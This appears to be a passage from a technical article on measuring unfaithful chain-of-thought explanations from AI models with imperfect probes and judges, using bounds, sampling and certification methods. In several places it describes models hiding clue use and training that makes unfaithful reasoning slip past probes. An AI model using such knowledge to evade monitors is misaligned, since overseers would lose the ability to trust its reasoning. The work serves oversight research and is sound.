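This table gives A a sensitivity of 240 out of 246, or 0.98, and a specificity of 63 out of 133, or 0.47. The true values are 0.80 and 0.90. The overseer knows that one in ten cases in the second row was verified, so multiplying that row by ten restores the original table. If the overseer had verified no cleared explanations, there would be no way to restore it.

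METR's count of three has this limitation because the researchers reviewed by hand only the responses that an AI judge flagged, so the count leaves out any unfaithful response that the judge missed. But the main finding would hold even if the judge had caught only one unfaithful response in ten, since there would then have been about 30 among the 21,272, or 0.14%.

### Correcting a cheap probe with a random sample

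If the overseer only wants to know how common unfaithful explanations are, a random verified sample makes a latent class model unnecessary. Prediction-powered inference uses the probe's verdicts on every explanation and the verified sample to correct them:

prevalence = share of all explanations flagged + (misses − false flags in the sample) / sample size.

Suppose 5% of 10,000 explanations are unfaithful. Probe A flags 1,350 of the 10,000, or 13.5%. The overseer verifies a random 400 of the 10,000 and, if the sample is typical, finds 20 unfaithful explanations. Probe A missed four of these and wrongly flagged 38 of the 380 faithful ones. The correction is therefore (4 − 38) / 400, or −8.5 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 13.5% to 5%.

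The method is valid because of how the researchers drew the sample, as *Quantifying and Correcting* explains, and it makes no assumption about how the probe errs. The estimate would be right on average even if the probe shared errors with every other probe or did worse than chance.

The estimate can still be imprecise. In this example, its standard error is about 1.5 points, but it would have been 1.1 points if the overseer had ignored the probe and counted the 20 unfaithful explanations among the 400. The probe wrongly flags so many explanations that correcting for these errors adds more noise than its verdicts remove.

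The refined version that Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) use in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* avoids this. It scores each explanation by the estimated chance that it is unfaithful given the probe's result, here 30% if flagged and 1% if cleared, instead of 1 or 0. It also weights each verified case by the number of cases it stands for, so the overseer can verify flagged explanations more often. With equal sampling, the standard error falls to about 1.0 points, only slightly better than ignoring the probe. In the set where 30% of explanations are unfaithful, the standard error falls more, from 2.3 points to 1.7. To do as well without the probe, the overseer would need to verify about 740 explanations instead of 400.

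All of this requires a way to verify *ordinary* explanations. For a narrow claim, such as "the hint changed the answer and the text leaves this out", the repeated questioning and careful reading described earlier may be a good enough reference, though it takes a lot of work. No such reference exists for the broad claim that a text gives the model's real reasons, so the overseer would have to use constructed cases, which are not a random sample of ordinary explanations. How useful these cases are depends on whether a probe has the same error rates on both kinds of explanation.

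### Why tests look better on clear-cut cases

A medical test's accuracy depends on which patients researchers try it on, which is called a spectrum effect. The test may look excellent when they compare people in an advanced stage of a disease with healthy volunteers. It will usually do worse in a clinic, where it has to distinguish mild cases from patients who have similar symptoms for other reasons. Researchers can study this effect by recording features of each patient. *Understanding the Influence of Patient Factors on Accuracy and Decision-Making* did this in dentistry, using several raters to see which conditions made diagnosis difficult.

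Constructed explanations are probably clear-cut cases. In the Rihanna example, the edited fact is in the prompt, so the faithful explanation repeats the prompt and the false one contradicts it. Few real unfaithful explanations are this easy to detect.

In an earlier example, each probe flagged 95% of blatant unfaithful explanations and 65% of subtle ones. Suppose all the known-answer cases are blatant, while ordinary unfaithful explanations are half blatant and half subtle. The overseer would believe the sensitivity is 0.95 when it is 0.80. With the usual 31% of explanations flagged, the Rogan-Gladen formula would then give a prevalence of 24.7%, when the true value is 30%. The error is larger for cleared explanations, because the overseer would think 1.8% of them are unfaithful when 8.7% are.

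Accuracy does not even carry over well from one constructed set to another. In Zaman and Srivastava's tests, the graded truncation probe scored 0.84 on fact-checking with the model Gemma 2 9B, but 0.44 on multi-step questions, which is slightly worse than guessing.

In a milder example, METR built a second AI judge to detect from a chain of thought whether the model had used a clue. METR refined the judge on responses from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where it caught 99.7% of clue use and wrongly flagged 0.05% of responses that had no clue. On new prompts and all three models, it still caught 99.3% of clue use but wrongly flagged 3.8% of responses that had no clue. If one response in a hundred used a clue, the share of flags that were correct would fall from 95% to 21%.

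### When the judge's errors depend on the text

Ameur and colleagues (November 2026) analyse the same problem for AI judges that decide whether an agent has completed a task. The judge reads the agent's trajectory, which is the record of its actions, tool calls and outputs. Evaluators often measure the judge's error rates once and use them to correct every agent's scores. But different agents produce different kinds of trajectories, and some may be harder to judge than others.

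The paper quotes an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web tasks with expert labels. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of trajectories, but only 18% to 48% among those that were long or hit a length limit. The paper does not rerun that analysis or claim that length caused the drop, since longer tasks may differ in other ways.

The error that results from using the wrong rates has an exact formula. In the terms used here, with *p* as the true prevalence, it is

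[*p* × (actual − assumed sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × (assumed − actual specificity)] / assumed J.

For the blatant and subtle explanations above, this is 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.95) / 0.85, or −5.3 percentage points, the gap between the true rate of 30% and the estimate of 24.7%. Such errors can reverse a comparison. If a second model had 27% unfaithful explanations, all blatant, its estimate would be correct, but it would look worse than the first model. In the researchers' simulation of four agents, correction with a single pair of error rates never recovered the right ranking in 250 attempts.

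Asking the judge several times and taking the majority does not reliably help, because repetition makes a judge more consistent even where it is usually wrong. If a judge recognises 30% of the successes among long trajectories, and its repeated answers vary independently, taking the majority of three answers lowers that to 22%.

#### How far error rates can carry over

The overseer could instead measure error rates separately for each kind of text. Ameur and colleagues show what this requires. The labelled cases must include both true states for every kind of text that the overseer wants to assess, and the judge must be informative on each kind. For a kind with no labelled cases, neither the judge's verdicts on it nor its record elsewhere can determine the true rate. (What the overseer can still give is a range.)

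Meeting this requirement takes many labels even in a simple setting. The researchers sorted trajectories into 48 types by length, task family and number of tool calls, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures of each type. In their simulation, 600 labels covered types that made up only 21% of the trajectories of interest, and the resulting estimates had an average error of 19 percentage points. With 4,800 labels, coverage rose to 80% and the error fell to 8 points. Verifying a random 12% of the trajectories of interest gave an error of about 2 points, regardless of the number of earlier labels. The data were partly synthetic, and the researchers say the method still needs to be tested on real agents.

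A further assumption is that, for a given type and true state, the judge errs equally often on labelled and new cases. This is hard to defend for explanations. Edited facts and maths clues cover short factual questions and competition problems, but an overseer may care about the reasoning of an agent that has been writing software for hours, and no known-answer case described here resembles that. Even where the topic and length match, an artificial clue may leave traces in the wording that make the explanation easier to judge.

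Known-answer cases are more useful for showing that a probe is bad than that it is good. If a probe cannot tell a faithful explanation from a blatantly false one, there is little reason to trust it when the difference is subtle, but passing this test is much weaker evidence that it works on subtle cases.

### Training against a probe

Error rates can also change when a developer uses the probe in training. If the developer rewards a model for explanations that the probe does not flag, the training encourages both faithful explanations and unfaithful ones of a kind that the probe misses.

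In the running example, the probe flags 240 unfaithful explanations. Suppose that after training, 80 of these have become faithful, 80 are still unfaithful but no longer flagged, and 80 are still unfaithful and still flagged. For simplicity, suppose also that the probe still wrongly flags 10% of faithful explanations.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unfaithful | 30% | 22% |
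| Probe's sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Share flagged | 31% | 15.8% |
| Estimate using the old error rates | 30% | 8% |
| Cleared explanations that are unfaithful | 8.7% | 16.6% |

The training made fewer explanations unfaithful, but the overseer would believe the improvement was far larger than it is. A cleared explanation is now nearly twice as likely to be unfaithful as before, so an overseer who relies mostly on cleared explanations is worse off.

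How often models take the second route has to be tested. METR points to research in which training against unwanted behaviour made it harder to detect without stopping it, and asks whether the same would happen with complex behaviour for which the model needs its written reasoning. Its own tests give some reason for optimism, because expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide their use of clues and failed with the hard clues. But they used only prompts, and training might well be more effective. In the FaithMATE experiments described earlier, training towards faithfulness metrics sometimes improved a score by adding a false claim that supported the answer.

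Developers can create this pressure unintentionally. Korbak and colleagues distinguish reasoning models, whose developers mostly reward the final result and not the chain of thought directly, from older models that write out their reasoning only when prompted. The older models' chains of thought face the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output. A developer who starts rewarding chains of thought for how they look therefore changes what a judge's verdict means, even if the training includes no probes.

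A developer can keep some probes out of training and use them only for measurement. This protects the error rates best if the reserved probes work differently from the one used in training. If both are language models reading the same text, explanations trained to pass one may also pass the other, and the two will then miss more of the same cases than before.

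## What an overseer could report and defend

People mostly rely on explanations that no probe has flagged. They need to know what share of these are unfaithful anyway, but the estimate can be badly wrong if the probes share errors.

In the running example, A and B share errors while C errs independently. Of 10,000 explanations, 3,000 are unfaithful. Both A and B miss 360 of those (12%), and C also misses a fifth of the 360, so all three clear 72 unfaithful explanations. They also all clear 5,387 faithful ones (7,000 × 0.855 × 0.90). So 72 of the 5,459 explanations that all three clear are unfaithful, or 1.3%.

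An overseer who fits the independence model to the same verdicts estimates that 3,085 explanations are unfaithful, with miss rates of 9.4% each for probes A and B and 30.3% for C. Under this model, only about 8 of those explanations (3,085 × 0.094 × 0.094 × 0.303) would pass all three probes.

| | Cleared by all three | Unfaithful among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B share errors: truth | 5,459 | 72 | 1.3% |
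| A and B share errors: independence model | 5,459 | 8 | 0.15% |
| If all errors really were independent | 5,127 | 24 | 0.47% |

The true risk is almost nine times the estimate, yet the estimated prevalence of 30.9% is close to the true 30% because the model's errors nearly cancel. The model overestimates the number of unfaithful explanations by about 335 where only A and B flag, and underestimates it by 269 where only C flags and by 64 among the all-clears. An error of 64 is small in a set of 10,000, but the all-clears contain only 72 unfaithful explanations. An accurate prevalence estimate is therefore no evidence that the all-clear estimate is accurate.

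Repeating a medical test may not detect more disease, because both tests can miss the same patient. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,309 patients in Oxford who took the same stool test twice, ten of whom had colorectal cancer. The first test detected nine of the ten. If repeat tests erred independently, the pair would detect 99% of cancers, but the second test missed the same patient, so the pair's sensitivity stayed at 90%. This estimate is imprecise because there were only ten cancers (the 95% interval is 60% to 98%).

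When nobody has measured the correlation, Fanshawe and colleagues suggest trying several values. With correlations of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, the pair's sensitivity would be 97%, 95% and 92%. In the running example, the all-clear risk rises from 0.5% to 2.1% as the correlation between A's and B's errors goes from 0 to 1. To calculate this, the overseer must already know each probe's error rates and which pair shares errors.

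### Bounds that do not need independence

An overseer could instead make no assumption about how errors depend on each other. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that the verdicts alone then reveal nothing about prevalence, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The proof takes one line. Let *f* be the observed distribution of verdict patterns, and suppose that unfaithful and faithful explanations both have exactly this distribution. Then, for every prevalence *p*,

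*p* × *f* + (1 − *p*) × *f* = *f*.

Every prevalence of unfaithful explanations fits the data perfectly, however many probes there are. Requiring probes to flag unfaithful explanations at least as often as faithful ones doesn't help, because the two rates could be equal. Requiring probes to be better than chance hardly helps, because the difference could be tiny.

What does help is outside evidence that a probe reaches some minimum accuracy. Suppose its sensitivity is at least *a*, its specificity is at least *b*, and it flags a share *w* of explanations. The flagged unfaithful explanations make up at least *p* × *a* of the whole set, so *w* cannot be smaller than that. And *w* is largest if the probe catches every unfaithful explanation and wrongly flags as many faithful ones as *b* allows, so it cannot exceed *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). Rearranging these two limits gives

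(*w* + *b* − 1) / *b* ≤ prevalence ≤ *w* / *a*.

In the running example, *w* is 0.31. If the overseer can defend minimums of *a* = 0.70 and *b* = 0.85, the prevalence lies between 19% (0.16 / 0.85) and 44% (0.31 / 0.70), whatever errors the probes share. Applying the same minimums to all three probes and using every pattern of verdicts narrows the range only slightly, to between 20% and 43%. More verdicts would not narrow it further, but better evidence about accuracy would. With weaker minimums of 0.50 and 0.70, the range for one probe is 1% to 62%.

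Medical statisticians have used similar reasoning to assess tests against an imperfect reference. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) re-examines a common COVID-19 antigen test that missed 15.4% of the people who tested positive by PCR. If PCR detects 90% of infections and has no false positives, the antigen test's true miss rate is between 20% and 23.9%. It reaches 23.9% if the antigen test also misses everyone PCR misses (0.9 × 15.4% + 10%). These bounds are narrow enough to be useful, and they exclude the published figure of 15.4%.

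#### A test on toxic text

Chen and colleagues illustrate their bounds with 1,000 text responses, of which experts judged 65% toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the same responses, with a sensitivity of 0.795 and a specificity of 0.871. Using those two values as minimums gives a prevalence between 49.7% and 70.7%. Labels from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 were less accurate and did not narrow the range.

The accuracy figures are estimates, so the researchers also replaced them with lower confidence limits, which widened the range to between 46.8% and 74.4%. Both ranges contain the true 65%, but this is limited evidence for the method because the accuracy figures came from the same 1,000 responses. The example shows how wide such bounds are when the minimums are right. It does not test whether minimums from one set of texts hold on another.

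In the same data, all three models cleared the same 348 responses as non-toxic, but based on the published figures, about 92 of those (27%) were toxic. If the models had made their errors independently, with the same individual accuracies, the share would have been 12%.

### Proving that some judge is wrong

When two judges give opposite verdicts on the same explanation, at least one of them is wrong, and we can know this without knowing the right answer. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, turned this observation into a test for judges that give yes-or-no verdicts. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, extends it to judges with more than two possible answers. For probes, the test would work as follows:

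1. Choose a minimum accuracy that every judge should reach on both unfaithful and faithful explanations.
2. Suppose that none of the explanations is unfaithful, then one, then two, and so on up to all of them.
3. For each number, check whether the judges' flag counts would allow all of them to reach the minimum.
4. If no number allows it, at least one judge falls short.

If two judges' flag rates differ by *d*, those rates alone are enough to show that at least one judge has a sensitivity or specificity no higher than 1 − *d*. By the bounds above, each judge's flag rate implies a range for the prevalence, and the two ranges would not overlap if both judges' sensitivity and specificity were above 1 − *d*.

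For example, on sycophancy hints, Young's pipeline flagged 2.8% of the chains of thought as failing to acknowledge the hint, and the judge flagged 46.1%. The two classifiers therefore cannot both be more than 57% accurate on both the chains that acknowledge the hint and the chains that don't. If both were at least 60% accurate on each kind, the pipeline's flag rate would imply that at most 5% of the chains fail to acknowledge the hint, while the judge's would imply at least 10%.

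Corrada-Emmanuel applied the full method to 25 comparisons of chatbot answers. GPT-4 and the creators of a benchmark had each graded every comparison as a win for one side, a win for the other, or a tie. The creators graded ten as ties and GPT-4 graded three. No possible answer key would make both graders more than 46% accurate on all three grades. Judged against the majority of human experts, GPT-4 was right on only 14% of the ties, which justified the method's alarm but was far below the 46% limit.

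The method has no false positives in the sense that its conclusion follows logically from the verdicts. But it cannot identify which judge is at fault, and it cannot detect judges that make the same mistakes. In the running example, all three probes flag 31% of explanations, so comparing flag rates reveals no disagreement. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) notes in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that comparing verdicts item by item can reveal more. A and C disagree on 22.2% of explanations, so at least one of them is wrong on at least 11.1%. (Each is actually wrong on 13%.) Because A and B share errors, they disagree on only 11.1%, and the same argument proves only that at least one of them is wrong on at least 5.6%.

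The logic also assumes that each item has one right answer. Young's pipeline and judge use different definitions of an acknowledgement, so each could be accurate by its own definition. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that the answer key may be the problem. An overseer who gets this alarm should therefore compare the judges' instructions before concluding that either judge is inaccurate.

### Estimating a rate

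The best way to estimate what share of explanations are unfaithful is to verify a random sample, if there is a trustworthy way to verify them. Ameur and colleagues recommend this as the default, with panels of AI judges as a secondary check. In one of their simulations with three judges, the average error of an estimate made without labels grew from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges' errors became more dependent on one another. With human labels for a random 10% of cases, the average error never exceeded 1 point.

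Even a random sample can mislead if the overseer keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look decisive. In another simulation, the same researchers recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every case, up to 3,000 cases. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5% of runs, though they were wider.

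Without verification, the overseer can give bounds if there is evidence for the minimum accuracies on the kind of text being judged. That evidence would usually come from known-answer cases, which tend to be easier than ordinary ones, so the minimums should be well below the measured accuracies. The bounds are less informative when unfaithful explanations are rare. In the set where 5% of explanations are unfaithful and a probe flags 13.5%, the same minimums of 0.70 and 0.85 give a range of 0% to 19%.

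A middle course is to allow for a limited amount of shared error. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, three judges assess an AI agent whose true success rate is 52.5%. Assuming the judges' errors are independent gives an estimate of 50.2%. Allowing for as much dependence as the simulation contained gives a range of 41.3% to 59.7%, and allowing for half as much gives 45.7% to 54.7%. The limit on dependence has to come from outside evidence because it cannot be estimated from the verdicts. Without such evidence, Ameur and colleagues advise reporting the independence estimate with a curve showing how the result changes as the assumed dependence grows.

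A single percentage from a latent class model is hard to defend as a headline figure, but an overseer could reasonably report it as one of several results, with its assumption stated.

### Comparing two models

An overseer may only want to know which of two models gives faithful explanations more often. If a probe is better than chance and has the same error rates on both models, the model it flags more often gives unfaithful explanations more often. The overseer doesn't need to know the error rates or whether the probe shares errors with other probes.

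The assumption of equal error rates often seems to be wrong. Young's pipeline and judge rank Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B in opposite orders, so if the two classifiers measure the same thing, the assumption cannot hold for both.

A large enough gap can make up for this. The reasoning is the same as for two judges. If one classifier's flag rates on two models differ by *d*, they put the models in the right order as long as the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both above 1 − *d* on each model, even if those values differ between the models.

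| Models compared | Judge's flag rates | Accuracy needed to trust the order |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 60.3% and 10.1% | Above 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B | 31.7% and 19.0% | Above 87.3% |

An overseer could defend the ranking in the first row, which all three of Young's classifiers produce. The ranking in the second row depends on an accuracy that nobody has demonstrated, and the pipeline's result contradicts it. Both comparisons cover only the cases in which each model switched to the hinted answer.

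A large number of verdicts can also make a comparison look more certain than it is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* criticises tests that count every judge's vote as a separate observation, because ten judges who read the same response share errors. Related tasks cause a similar problem. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 software tasks, ten from each of 40 code repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations. Grouping them by repository reduced this to 3.5%. An overseer who tests many explanations of similar questions should group them in the same way.

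### Raising an alarm

An overseer who wants to warn that many explanations are unfaithful needs only the lower bound, which depends on the probe's specificity but not its sensitivity. With *w* = 0.31 and *b* = 0.85, at least 19% of explanations are unfaithful, even if the probe misses most of them.

Specificity is usually the easier of the two to measure because faithful explanations are easier to collect, as METR's maths problems with complex clues showed. The overseer still has to argue that the probe performs similarly on ordinary explanations, but can also report that specificity there would have to be 0.69 or lower for all the flags to be false alarms.

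Present probes are best suited to raising alarms, because a mistaken alarm usually leads only to an unnecessary investigation, while a mistaken reassurance may leave a serious problem in place. The logical method can also warn of problems with the probes themselves. It requires even less, only that the judges apply the same definition to the same explanations.

### Certifying that explanations can be trusted

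Certification depends on the all-clear risk, which depends on how often the probes miss the same unfaithful explanations. Each probe's accuracy alone does not determine this. In the running example, each probe misses 600 of the 3,000 unfaithful explanations. The three probes do not agree often enough for all of them to have missed the same 600, which would have made 11% of the 5,459 all-clears unfaithful. Even if the overseer knew every error rate exactly, the verdicts would be consistent with any all-clear risk from 0% to 3.5%. If the overseer knew only the minimums of 0.70 and 0.85, the range would be 0% to 14%.

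Few overseers would certify a set of explanations based on an estimate of between 0% and 14%. The independence model's estimate of 0.15% looks far more reassuring, but only because it assumes that errors are independent, which the overseer can't check. Experience with AI judges suggests that this assumption is unsafe. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

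Veterinary authorities have a more careful way to certify that something is absent. A country that wants to trade cattle may have to show that its herds are free of an infection. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, explain that absolute proof is impossible, since nobody can test every animal with a perfect test. Instead, the authorities define a case, a population, a period, and a "design prevalence", the level of infection that they want to be able to rule out. If infection were at that level, the chance of finding no cases in a random sample of *n* animals would be

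(1 − design prevalence × sensitivity)^*n*.

An overseer could apply this formula to a random sample of all-clear explanations. To rule out a risk of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the overseer would have to check 299 of them with a perfect method and find none unfaithful. In the running example, where the risk is 1.3%, the overseer would have a 98% chance of finding at least one unfaithful explanation, in which case the certificate would rightly be refused.

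If the checking method catches only 80% of unfaithful explanations, the sample has to grow to 373, and if it catches only 40%, the sample has to grow to 748. The 40% figure may be more realistic, since any unfaithful explanations left after three probes are probably the hard ones to catch. The required sample size depends on the method's sensitivity to these cases rather than to unfaithful explanations in general.

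This approach could support a certificate for a narrow claim, such as "fewer than 1% of these explanations hide a planted hint that changed the answer", because an overseer can check it through repeated questioning and careful reading. The certificate would apply only to one version of the model and to similar tasks, and it would no longer be reliable if the developer later trained the model against the probes. An overseer cannot currently defend a certificate for the broad claim that explanations give a model's real reasons, because nobody has a way to check that claim with known sensitivity.

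### What to put in the report

The veterinary guideline STARD-BLCM is a good model for describing the analysis. A report on model explanations should include at least the following:

1. The claim that the probes tested, in one sentence, and the full instructions given to any human or AI judge.
2. Every dependence structure that the analysts tried, including independence. For each, the report should say which probes could share errors, why, and what evidence supports any limit on how much.
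3. The range of results, with separate ranges for the prevalence and the all-clear risk. In the running example, minimum accuracies of 0.70 and 0.85 give 20% to 43% for the prevalence and 0% to 14% for the all-clear risk. The independence model's 30.9% and 0.15% can appear beside them, labelled as such.
4. The known-answer checks, with the number of faithful and unfaithful cases, the lower confidence limits for each probe's accuracy, and the ways in which these cases differ from ordinary explanations.
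5. The population covered, meaning the model versions, tasks and dates, and the share of explanations for which a probe gave no verdict.

The overseer should also keep each probe's verdict on each explanation, not just the number of flags. When Chen and colleagues used only the number of votes per response in the toxicity data, the range for the prevalence nearly doubled in width, to 34.8%–73.1%. For a larger set of 28,194 responses, only the vote counts remained, and the upper bound was 100%.
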